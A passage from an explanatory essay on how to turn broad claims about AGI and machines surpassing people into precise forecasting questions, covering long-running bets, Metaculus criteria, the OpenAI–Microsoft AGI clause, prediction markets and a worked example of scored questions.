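| Foil C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The computer passes the ranking test because it ties with A and beats B, although all three judges found C more human than the computer. Passing it seems fair, since A and B are also people.

Even these rules have a gap. Every session consists of at least three trials, but the rules don't state how many of them the computer has to pass. Suppose it has a one-in-three chance of convincing each judge that it is human. Its chance of convincing at least two of the three in a given trial is

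$$3 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 = \tfrac{7}{27} \approx 26\%$$

If the trials are independent, its chance of passing this part of the test in a three-trial session depends heavily on how the committee fills the gap.

| Trials it has to pass | Chance |
|---|---|
| At least one | 59% |
| At least two | 17% |
| All three | 2% |

The committee can settle this before the final session in 2029, because it can write detailed rules. But two of its members represent the bettors, and by then each may know which reading favours his side.

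A judge with a stake in the outcome isn't always lenient. In June 2014, organisers at the University of Reading announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed the Turing test, because it had convinced a third of the judges in five-minute chats that it was human. Kurzweil rejected the claim, although he had more to gain from accepting it than almost anyone.

The rules' definition of a human is outdated. It describes a person as understood in 2001, whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even externally. Kurzweil and Kapor presumably wanted to stop the foils from answering with a computer's help. Read literally, though, the definition might exclude anyone who relies on a chatbot at work, and it applies to the judges and the committee as well as the foils.

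The bet is still open. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked Metaculus forecasters about it, and by October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. The administrator may be a weaker point than the rules. Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, complains that the foundation's betting website was almost unusable for several years, and suggests shutting the project down. If that happened before 2029, nobody would be left to break a deadlock over the third committee member.

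### Exam grades and a list of ten tasks

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a midterm from his labour economics course and graded its answers a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett, who wrote that Metaculus question, that no AI would earn A's on at least five of six of his exams by the end of January 2029.

GPT-4 came out two months later and got an A on the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. Some of Caplan's readers suspected that it had learned the answers he had posted on his blog, so he gave it a newer exam, and it got another A. Two A's weren't enough to meet the terms, but after that the outcome depended less on progress in AI than on someone running more exams and Caplan marking them.

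Caplan is both a bettor and the only examiner, so he could easily have marked harshly. To his credit, he awarded grades that hurt his own side, but a stranger couldn't have known in advance that he would. Mixing the AI's script in with the students' and marking them all blind would have removed that doubt with little extra work. The terms also don't specify what an A on these exams is supposed to show. A student who gets one has probably learned to think about wages and hiring, but a language model might get one without being able to advise a firm on either.

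At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, whose five tasks for AGI were mentioned earlier, made a broader bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI systems can do at least eight of the following ten tasks by the end of 2027. They agreed on ten-to-one odds, with the money going to charity.

1. Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about the characters and plot.
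2. Do much the same with a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human involvement.
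8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same condition.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same condition.
10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can verify.

This list keeps four of Marcus's original five tasks and drops the one set in an unfamiliar kitchen. The bet doesn't require one machine to do everything, so Brundage could win with a collection of specialised systems.

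Brundage can't win unless AI does at least one of the vaguest tasks, the ones with "calibre" in their descriptions. If AI did everything except write the books and screenplays and make the discoveries, it would have done seven tasks, and he would lose. Prize committees won't be much help in judging the discoveries, because the Nobel committees usually wait years or decades. They honoured the developers of AlphaFold in 2024, unusually quickly, about four years after its breakthrough, and people had been closely involved in that work. The bet still has more than a year to run, and early in 2028 the panel will have to decide what a committee might do years later, perhaps in 2040.

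### Metaculus's two questions about general AI

The bettors could at least ask one another what they had meant. Metaculus has two long-running questions on general AI, with thousands of forecasts together, whose writers tried to avoid disputes by using published tests. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises the four criteria for "weakly general AI", which are the first four in this table. The last four are for the "first general AI system".

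| Criterion | State of the test |
|---|---|
| **Weak:** reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | **Discontinued.** The contest last ran in 2019 |
| Score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to | **Outdated.** Two of its designers co-wrote a paper on its defeat in 2022 |
| Reach the 75th percentile in the maths section of an SAT exam from about 2015–2020, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | **Outdated.** A digital exam has replaced the paper one, though old papers survive |
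| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Old, but still usable |
| **General:** pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to unmask the machine | No regular contest, so Metaculus's administrators decide whether a test was good enough |
| Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions | Usable |
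| Average 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject | **Outdated.** Leading models have passed 90% on average |
| Solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in APPS, with one attempt at each | **Outdated.** Developers now rarely report results on it |

The Loebner Prize was an odd choice of standard even while it existed. Its organisers gave a bronze medal every year to the most humanlike program, regardless of its quality, and never awarded the silver. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* cites Stuart Shieber's principle that a prize should reward an absolute achievement, not just the best entrant. The contest no longer runs, so Metaculus's administrators have to decide what it would have required. They read old transcripts, found that judges had asked the chatbots Winograd questions, and concluded that the test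 must have reasonably well-informed judges who try to expose the machine. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this criterion is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one.

In February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four weak criteria as met, leaving only the Atari game. He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd questions to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. But the question requires a single system to meet all four, and the clause quoted in Matuschak's notes rules out a system "cobbled together" from parts that each specialise in one task. The best-known Turing test result for GPT-4.5 also came from five-minute conversations judged by students and paid online volunteers, not by well-informed judges with plenty of time.

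A system could also have all the ability the question was meant to test and still fail. Developers train language models on a large part of the public web, which includes many SAT papers, so a model that could pass any maths exam might exceed the limit of ten. MMLU poses a bigger problem, because researchers who checked its questions by hand found errors in more than half of the virology questions they looked at, including wrong answers in the key. A system that knew virology perfectly could therefore score below 75% in that subject, and one that had memorised the mistakes could pass.

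Other forecasters worry that the criteria are too easy. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Its creator promised to rule on whether the first system to meet the general criteria deserved the name AGI. A handful of traders put the chance that it wouldn't at 76%. Both Metaculus questions were still open in late July 2026, and their administrators can accept close equivalents of several of the tests. That flexibility keeps the questions usable, but forecasters must also predict what the administrators will accept.

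### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

Under a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. A great deal of money depended on this clause. Willison (2026) traced its wording over seven years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

| Date | Terms |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft becomes OpenAI's preferred partner for selling some of its "pre-AGI technologies" |
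| 2023 (reported in December 2024) | AGI means systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion |
| October 2025 | If OpenAI declares AGI, an independent panel of experts has to verify it |
| February 2026 | The companies state that the definition and the process are unchanged |
| 27 April 2026 | Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032, no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to it run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |

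OpenAI's charter already defined AGI by economically valuable work, but as Willison points out, two companies signing an agreement need something more concrete. A profit figure looks concrete because accountants can add up profits and a court can order them to show how they did it.

Profit is still a bad measure of what the clause was about. OpenAI could earn $100 billion over enough years from advertising and ordinary subscriptions, without any system that could do most jobs. It could also build a system that did every job and earn very little, if three competitors had one too and they all cut their prices. The reported test also concerns systems with the *ability* to generate the profits, so the profits need not have been earned yet. A clairvoyant who could see OpenAI's accounts for 2035 would still need to know what the companies meant by "ability".

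OpenAI stood to recover its technology by declaring AGI, and Microsoft stood to lose it. For years, OpenAI's published account of its structure left that decision to OpenAI's own board. The panel of October 2025 was an obvious improvement, but it could only check a declaration that OpenAI had chosen to make.

The panel never ruled. Willison and The Verge both took the new terms of April 2026 to mean that the clause no longer applied. The companies agreed to stop making their payments depend on AGI, an outcome few people would have considered in 2019. No event had triggered the clause, and no deadline had passed.

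### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On 3 September 2026, 129 days after the clause ended, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that he was giving his personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reported that OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials.

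In a report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Six months earlier, a formal declaration would have sent the question to the expert panel, with Microsoft's rights at stake.

Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* sets the two dates side by side but rightly doesn't claim that one explains the other. Its more useful complaint is that OpenAI published a long list of scores for Astra but left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of paid work and the closest thing it has to a measure of what its charter describes. The missing score doesn't refute the claim, and even a high one wouldn't have proved it, but it is the first number to look for when holding Brockman to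 the charter.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but he and Brockman are using different thresholds. One such failure would refute the claim that a machine matches people at everything, but OpenAI's charter requires only most economically valuable work, so failing at a child's trivial task wouldn't rule Astra out. Walsh also objected to evidence OpenAI gave, Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which Brockman had boasted about. The games test how efficiently a player adapts to something new, which is only one part of intelligence. Rebecca Johnson, who had criticised OpenAI's definitions, didn't believe Astra was an AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it by, but the lack of a stable definition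 is equally a reason not to conclude that Astra isn't one.

Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AGI was "sort of" here, or close, and that announcing its arrival would have no significance. Walsh replied that the term still mattered to OpenAI because the company needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

### What the prediction markets were betting on

Several prediction markets had offered bets on whether a company would announce AGI, and Brockman's remark was close to the kind of event they described. One of these markets runs on the exchange Kalshi, and the wallet app Solflare displays its rules under *When will any company achieve AGI?* A company must officially announce that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI, and phrases such as "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" don't count.

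On a plain reading, "Welcome to the AGI era" fails this test. Brockman's clearest statement, as Tech Trenches quotes it, was "For me personally, I do think we're there", and a personal opinion isn't a company's official announcement. But the case is closer than it looks, because the rules allow traders to verify an announcement from a list of news outlets that includes Axios. The headline of Fried's Axios article attributes the welcome to OpenAI, and the article paraphrases Brockman as believing that the company "has reached AGI", which uses one of the four qualifying verbs. Someone who bet on "yes" could argue from that article alone, but the argument would fail because the announcement must be made "officially".

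Polymarket, another prediction market, had a narrower bet on whether OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027. It stood at 12% in early June 2026, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, which gave the bet a low grade for clarity because it relied on several sources with no rule for choosing between them. Polymarket settles its bets through a system called UMA. Somebody proposes an answer, which stands unless somebody else disputes it. Holders of UMA's digital token, who may have money on the outcome, vote on disputes. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived with Astra. His remark hadn't settled the matter four days later, on 7 September, when people were still betting on an announcement, judging by the headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026). It wouldn't satisfy Kalshi's rules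 either, because he wasn't announcing that his own company had achieved AGI.

These markets easily pass the clairvoyance test, since an announcement is a public event. But they measure what companies say, and a company can make the claim early for publicity or never make it. In June 2026, Kalshi's prices implied a 64% chance of an announcement before 2029 and a 73% chance before 2031. Together, these prices imply that if no company has made the claim by the start of 2029, the chance of one doing so in the following two years is only 25% (9 ÷ 36). This pattern makes more sense for a marketing term that companies will either use soon or drop than for a technology that improves every year.

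Insiders are a further problem, because the people who will make an announcement are best placed to predict it. Kalshi's rules bar anyone with material non-public information from trading. Drew reported in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies were scrambling to stop their employees from betting on what they knew, when wagers on a single OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million in a week.

### Grading your own forecast

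Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors named no judge for *AI 2027*, their scenario of runaway AI progress, so in early 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025 themselves. On the predictions with numbers, they estimated that progress was roughly 65% as fast as predicted, a pace at which one year of the scenario would take about eighteen months. They judged most of the other predictions to be about on schedule.

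One of those predictions was that by the middle of 2025 coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which they fix real software bugs. The best models that summer scored about 75%, so anyone can check that the prediction missed. Measuring how fast progress was compared with the prediction is harder, because the grader has to choose a starting score and could honestly choose different ones. From 65%, the models gained 10 of the 20 predicted points, or half. From 45%, they gained 30 of 40, or three quarters.

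Forecasters who grade themselves have the advantage of knowing what they meant. Their verdict is also fairly convincing when it goes against them, as the 65% did. It is much less convincing for the predictions without numbers, because the same people described how useful AI agents would be and then decided whether the agents matched that description. They also choose how to weight the predictions. A reader can check the result by regrading a random sample before looking at the forecasters' own grades.

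Even a perfect grade for 2025 would be little evidence for the intelligence explosion that made the scenario famous. The predictions for that year mostly extended existing trends, while the explosion comes later and depends on AI speeding up AI research. A forecaster can be right about the trend and wrong about the explosion, or can be a year late on the trend but still right about what follows.

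### How often questions fail

The same faults recur in these cases. Some criteria, such as $100 billion in profit, can be met without the ability they were meant to indicate. Tests go out of use, judges have a stake in the answer, and unforeseen events occur. People who write questions on other subjects have the same problems, and there are some figures on how often.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%. An annulled question gets no answer, so nobody is scored on it. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents write 1,499 questions about events in the last months of 2025, then asked an expert forecaster to check a random 100. The forecaster judged that three should be annulled, and from this Bosse and colleagues estimated a rate of about 4%. They present this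 as better than Metaculus, but their 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the two rates could be the same.

In all three cases the data source had failed. A US government shutdown had stopped the collection of one set of figures, and in the other two cases the sources named in the questions didn't publish the data needed. The AI agents that resolved the questions missed two of these failures and answered those questions anyway. Three copies of the main agent disagreed about 131 of the 1,499 questions, or 9%, even though other agents had already filtered out any question that looked ambiguous.

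A question can also resolve in an unsatisfying way. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that prediction-market traders have coined a rude word for someone who foresees events correctly but loses the bet on a technicality. The annulment rate doesn't include these cases, because the questions did resolve.

Bosse and colleagues' questions ran for three months at most. If a prediction had only a 3% chance each year of losing a source or a test that it relied on, a bet as long as Kurzweil and Kapor's 27 years would have a

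$$1 - 0.97^{27} \approx 56\%$$

chance of outliving something it depends on.

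## Can a broad claim be made precise without losing its point?

A forecasting question can last fifty years, resolve without a dispute and still miss what people wanted to know. People who wonder whether machines will surpass humans want to know whether anyone will need their work, who will be in charge, or what their children should learn. Few of them care whether a machine can solve pronoun puzzles or assemble a model Ferrari.

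Any precise substitute for a broad claim can resolve differently from what people care about. A system could meet every one of Metaculus's criteria for general AI and still be useless in a hospital. Machines could also run most hospitals while the question stayed open because nobody had tested whether they could assemble the model Ferrari that the criteria require. The Metaculus question *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved "no", but it covered only what labs claimed, so anyone who thought AGI already existed could still think so.

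The mismatch probably also favours machines. Question writers, like the benchmark makers Naam criticised, prefer tasks that are easy to mark, and AI developers can have a system practise those tasks millions of times. A list of easily checked questions will therefore contain too many of the tasks that machines master first, and readers may conclude from it that machines have surpassed people long before they have.

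Loose questions also let more people join the discussion. A nurse, an economist and a bricklayer can all say when they think machines will surpass people, and their reasons will show which abilities they think matter. They may have nothing to say about when a program will solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS. A precise question also settles some disagreements before the discussion starts, such as whether physical work counts.

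This is a good reason to begin with a loose question, but not to average the answers. If the nurse says 2060 because she is thinking of bedside care, and the economist says 2035 because he is thinking of wages, the average of their dates isn't a forecast of any one event.

### AGI as a milestone and as a goal

Some critics would drop the broad claim altogether. In AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI, unlike the atomic bomb, would have no observable moment of arrival and would not change the world at once. In their view, no level of AI ability has special significance that would mark AGI's arrival. Its economic effects would take decades, because businesses would first have to develop products, train staff and reorganise, as they did with electricity and computers.

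Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a flaw in each. Definitions based on impact, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, describe the state of the world rather than a system. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients, so no laboratory test of the AI can settle the question. Definitions based on a system's internals, such as whether it truly understands causes, are hard to apply because nobody can observe them directly. Definitions based on behaviour usually rely on benchmarks, which developers can learn to beat without making anything useful.

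They conclude that a company's declaration of AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on. That was too strong in May 2025, when Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology still depended on such a declaration. Their argument is also a stronger objection to treating AGI as an event than to forecasting. A claim about what machines will do better than people by 2076 can be true or false even if the change takes forty years and nobody notices when it is complete.

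They do allow that AI that speeds up AI research might cause a sudden change, and they want early warning of it. A system could meet the usual definitions of AGI without being able to speed up AI research, or the reverse, so a forecaster worried about such a change should ask about that ability directly.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to AGI as a goal. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, where researchers use the same word and assume they share a goal. Another is "generality debt", where researchers put off decisions about what a system is for by calling it general. They recommend many specific goals and want more disciplines and communities to help choose them.

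They also consider the reply that AGI only needs a better definition. They credit Morris and colleagues with a serious attempt and can't rule out its success, but they think the word is so hyped that people will read their hopes and fears into it however carefully it is defined. They also think disagreement about a word can be useful. For example, arguments about what "privacy" means let the idea adapt to new technology. If the same is true of "surpass", a single official definition would lose something even if everyone could apply it, which is a reason to write several precise questions instead of one.

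### Several questions for one claim

Parallel Forecast's *Open Problems* suggests two ways to make a broad term precise. Forecasters could number the term's meanings, as in AGI.d1, AGI.d2 and AGI.d3, or write a definition with adjustable numbers. Its example of the second is the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's definition of HLMI, in which a computer system outperforms the median-skilled employee in 95% of occupations, with no more than 6 months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the employee's cost. Forecasters could write this as HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000) and change one number at a time.

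A forecaster might give HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000) a 60% chance by 2040 and HLMI(0.95, 6, 1) only a 20% chance by the same year. She evidently expects machines to be able to do the work long before they are cheap enough to hire. A single date for "HLMI" would not show this difference.

But the number of questions grows quickly. Three settings for each of the three numbers make 27 questions, and few people will answer them all. Once the results are in, people can also pick the question whose result supports their view, unless they agreed beforehand which answers would make the broad claim true.

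### An index with stated weights

An index combines the answers to several questions into one number. Metaculus has built one for how ready the world will be for AGI in 2030, on a scale from −100 to 100. Its creators ran a workshop where they told participants to assume that AGI would arrive in 2030, and asked which three questions they would put to an oracle about the world just before then. The group narrowed down the suggestions, and each participant divided ten points among those that remained. Eight questions scored highest, with two tied for first place. One was about laws to make AI companies keep their safety commitments, submit to outside audits and be more open, and the other was about a public list of AI safety incidents.

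The index is a weighted average of forecasts. For example, suppose that a certain "yes" counts as 100 and a certain "no" as −100. Three questions with weights of 5, 3 and 2 and probabilities of 80%, 40% and 50% then give

$$100 \times \frac{5(2 \times 0.8 - 1) + 3(2 \times 0.4 - 1) + 2(2 \times 0.5 - 1)}{10} = 24$$

The author reverses the sign for any question where a "yes" would be bad news. The index changes whenever the forecasts do, so people can learn from it before 2030.

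But very different situations can produce the same index value. Two equally weighted questions give an index of 0 if both are at 50%, or if one is a certain "yes" and the other a certain "no". Metaculus also admits that an author can set the weights by "vibes". It hopes readers will disagree with the weights, which are public, so a critic can at least recalculate the index with different ones.

### Conditional trees

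McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, chose questions by how much the answers would change a forecaster's mind. They started with the question of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

In interviews of about an hour each, 21 experts and three superforecasters gave a probability of extinction, then named earlier events that would raise or lower it, usually at three dates along one path. These events form a tree, in which each event changes the probabilities of what comes after it. The interviewees didn't have to word anything precisely, because a separate team turned their suggestions into 75 questions, often drafting several versions of each. The team also looked for cases where a question would resolve "yes" although the expert's event hadn't happened, or "no" although it had. Any question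 writer can use this check to address the objection that precise substitutes miss the point.

To measure how informative a question is, let *u* be a forecaster's present probability for the distant event, and *c* the chance that the nearer question resolves "yes". Her probability for the distant event will become *u*₁ after a "yes" and *u*₀ after a "no". Her uncertainty about an event with probability *x* is its entropy,

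$$H(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

which is highest at 50% and zero when she is certain. The share of her uncertainty that she can expect the answer to remove is

$$\frac{H(u) - \left[c\,H(u_1) + (1-c)\,H(u_0)\right]}{H(u)}$$

Here are three invented questions for a forecaster who gives the distant event a 10% chance.

| Chance of "yes" | Her probability after "yes" | After "no" | Uncertainty removed |
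|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 46% | 6% | 15.9% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 9.9% | 0.7% |

The last question is the most dramatic, but it is worth no more than the first because she almost certainly won't see a "yes". The best question is one whose answer would matter and has a fair chance of surprising her.

Eight superforecasters rated 13 of the interview questions, and seven of them also rated popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold for comparison. Among questions due in 2030, those from the interviews removed nine times as much uncertainty on average (p = .025). Among questions due later, the ratio was eleven, but this could be due to chance. The best interview question was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people without the world then reducing the risk of similar events. It removed 6.3% of the uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best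 question from the websites. Kurzweil and Kapor's bet on the Turing test removed 0.27%.

This is weak evidence that interviews produce better questions. The same eight people's quick first ratings had helped decide which interview questions reached the final comparison, which favours those questions. One person's strong opinion accounted for much of the top score. The popular questions were also at a disadvantage, since people often choose them because they are interesting in themselves rather than as signs of extinction. The forecasters also often struggled at first to give conditional probabilities that were consistent with one another.

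The value of a question also depends on whose uncertainty it is meant to reduce. One of the website questions was about "human-machine intelligence parity", which it defined by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. It removed 0.14% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, but 4.19% (about thirty times the share) for a few experts who were much more worried about extinction.

"Machines will surpass people" is harder to use than extinction as the top question in a tree of forecasting questions, because people haven't agreed on what it means. A forecaster could instead ask whether she will think in 2076 that machines have surpassed people, then look for the events that would most change her probability of saying yes. If someone else ranks the same events differently, they will have found out what they disagree about.

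### A panel that decides by majority

A panel can judge a broad claim without reducing it to one test. The Forecasting Research Institute relied on a panel when it asked its experts whether most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Besides the 90th-percentile standard mentioned earlier, its full definition requires the system to be commercially available, to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, and to beat the professionals of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. A footnote to the same article instead compares AI with "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of such tasks. Panellists could vote differently depending on which version they remembered.

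Like any forecast of a ruling, a forecast of the panel's vote depends partly on what the forecaster thinks of the judges. In an example from titotal, she thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid AI progress. If it happens, she gives the panel a 90% chance of calling it rapid, and if it doesn't, a 20% chance of calling it rapid anyway. Her forecast of the vote should be

$$0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2 \approx 36\%$$

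The institute's researchers defended asking about the panel because they wanted a question they could score and trusted the group more than any one expert, who might stubbornly insist on "rapid" whatever happened. titotal proposed also asking each person how likely they thought rapid progress was, and what share of the panel they would expect to recognise it. The answers would separate doubts about AI from doubts about the panel.

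Over fifty years most of a panel's members will retire or die, and their successors may use the word "surpass" differently. Publishing the exact vote helps a little, since a 51% majority is much weaker evidence than a 95% majority.

### Starting from a decision

Someone with a decision to make can start from the decision and work back to the question. Suppose a town can spend $2 million on retraining its truck drivers. If driverless trucks take over most local routes within ten years, the scheme will save the town $10 million, and otherwise it will save nothing. The scheme is worth paying for if the chance of a takeover is above 20% ($2 million divided by $10 million). A new forecast that raises the chance from 15% to 25% therefore changes what the town should do, but one that raises it from 40% to 70% does not, because the scheme was already worth paying for.

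The town also learns that it needs to ask who will be driving on its roads. That depends on laws, insurance and prices as well as on whether machines drive better than people.

The same question is of little use to a tax office or a parent. Someone who is just curious about machines and people has no decision to start from, and may be interested in what the town can ignore. This method therefore works best for choosing some of the questions in a set.

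### A worked example

Suppose someone says at the end of 2026, "Within fifty years machines will surpass people." The five questions below are an invented example of how to rewrite this claim, and nobody has adopted them.

The questions share a deadline of 31 December 2076 and a panel of seven judges appointed by the Royal Society, which has existed since 1660. If the Society closes, the oldest surviving national academy of sciences will appoint the panel instead. Nobody on the panel may own shares in an AI company or have made a forecast on these questions. The machine must be a single combination of programs and robots, assembled before the tests, that takes all of them without human help.

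The organisers draw new tasks for each test, because an existing benchmark might not last fifty years. They run the tests in 2036, 2056 and 2076, and a pass in any of those years counts.

| Question | People | Tasks | Metric and threshold | Rule for an awkward case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning** | Professionals with at least ten years' experience in 20 fields | 2,000 random problems from the past year's work, 100 in each field | Specialists who don't know the source prefer the machine's answer to a professional's on over 60% of problems, and on over half in at least 18 fields | If the specialists can't follow an answer, it counts as a tie (half a win) unless someone confirms it within a year |
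| **Perception and movement** | Adults aged 20 to 60 | 50 practical jobs in unfamiliar places, such as cooking a meal, folding washing and changing a tyre | The machine is faster than the median person, with no more failures or breakages, on at least 45 jobs | If builders have adapted homes for robots, half the tests take place in older homes without these aids |
| **Ability to do paid work** | Workers with at least a year's experience | Three months in each of 100 occupations, drawn in proportion to employment in 2026 | Supervisors rate the machine's work above the median worker's, and it costs less, in at least 90 occupations | If an occupation has died out, volunteers train for a year and provide the baseline |
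| **Employment** | Americans aged 25 to 54 | Any paid work | Fewer than 40% work at least 20 hours a week, averaged over the test year | Jobs that exist only because of a subsidy count, but the judges publish their number |
| **Company and care** | People who already provide each service | Visits to people who live alone, bereavement support, singing lessons, and coaching amateur teams | After three months with each, over half of those receiving the service choose to stay with the machine, in at least three of the four | If the machine could win on price or convenience, both services are free and keep the same hours |

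In the last test, people know whether they are dealing with a machine, because that may be part of what they value. They don't know in the reasoning test, because only the answer matters. The employment question is the one a tax office would need answered, though it doesn't measure ability.

The thresholds are partly arbitrary, and someone who would prefer 40 practical jobs to 45 can say so before the first test. The five questions also don't cover what a machine would have to do to surpass an old friend or a parent, because organisers can assign a visitor for three months but can't assign either of those.

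### When the answers disagree

In 2026, a forecaster gives a probability for each question, and the last round of tests produces the following invented results. The machine had not passed any of these tests earlier.

| Question | Her forecast | Result in 2076 | Answer | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 90% | Preferred on 83% of problems, ahead in all 20 fields | Yes | 0.01 |
| Perception and movement | 70% | Better at 41 of 50 jobs | No | 0.49 |
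| Ability to do paid work | 60% | Better and cheaper in 84 of 100 occupations | No | 0.36 |
| Employment | 50% | 37% work at least 20 hours a week | Yes | 0.25 |
| Company and care | 30% | Preferred for one of the four services | No | 0.09 |

Her average score is 0.24. She was right to be confident about reasoning but was too confident about housework. If she had said only that machines would surpass people, her prediction could not have been scored, and she and her critics could now each claim to be right, with her citing the first row as evidence and them citing the second.

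If the original speaker meant that machines would surpass people in every respect, or even on most of these questions, the claim was false. If he meant reasoning, it was true, at least in comparison with experienced professionals. Most people had stopped doing much paid work even though the machine fell short of the standard for the jobs of 2026. That could happen if employers settled for cheaper, worse work, or if people could live on income from taxes on machines. Someone who looked only at employment might have concluded that machines had become better at nearly every job.

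An index wouldn't settle the argument either, because the result depends on how the questions are weighted. On a scale from −100 to +100, two answers of "yes" and three of "no" give −20 if all five have equal weight. If reasoning is one of the "yes" answers and gets half the weight, with the rest shared equally, the same answers give +25.

Before any results came in, her five forecasts already limited what she could consistently believe about the broad claim. The chance of "yes" on all five was at most 30%, her lowest forecast, and the chance of at least one "yes" was at least 90%, her highest. If she had told a friend in 2026 that she was 90% sure machines would surpass people, the friend could have worked out from her forecasts that she didn't mean in everything.
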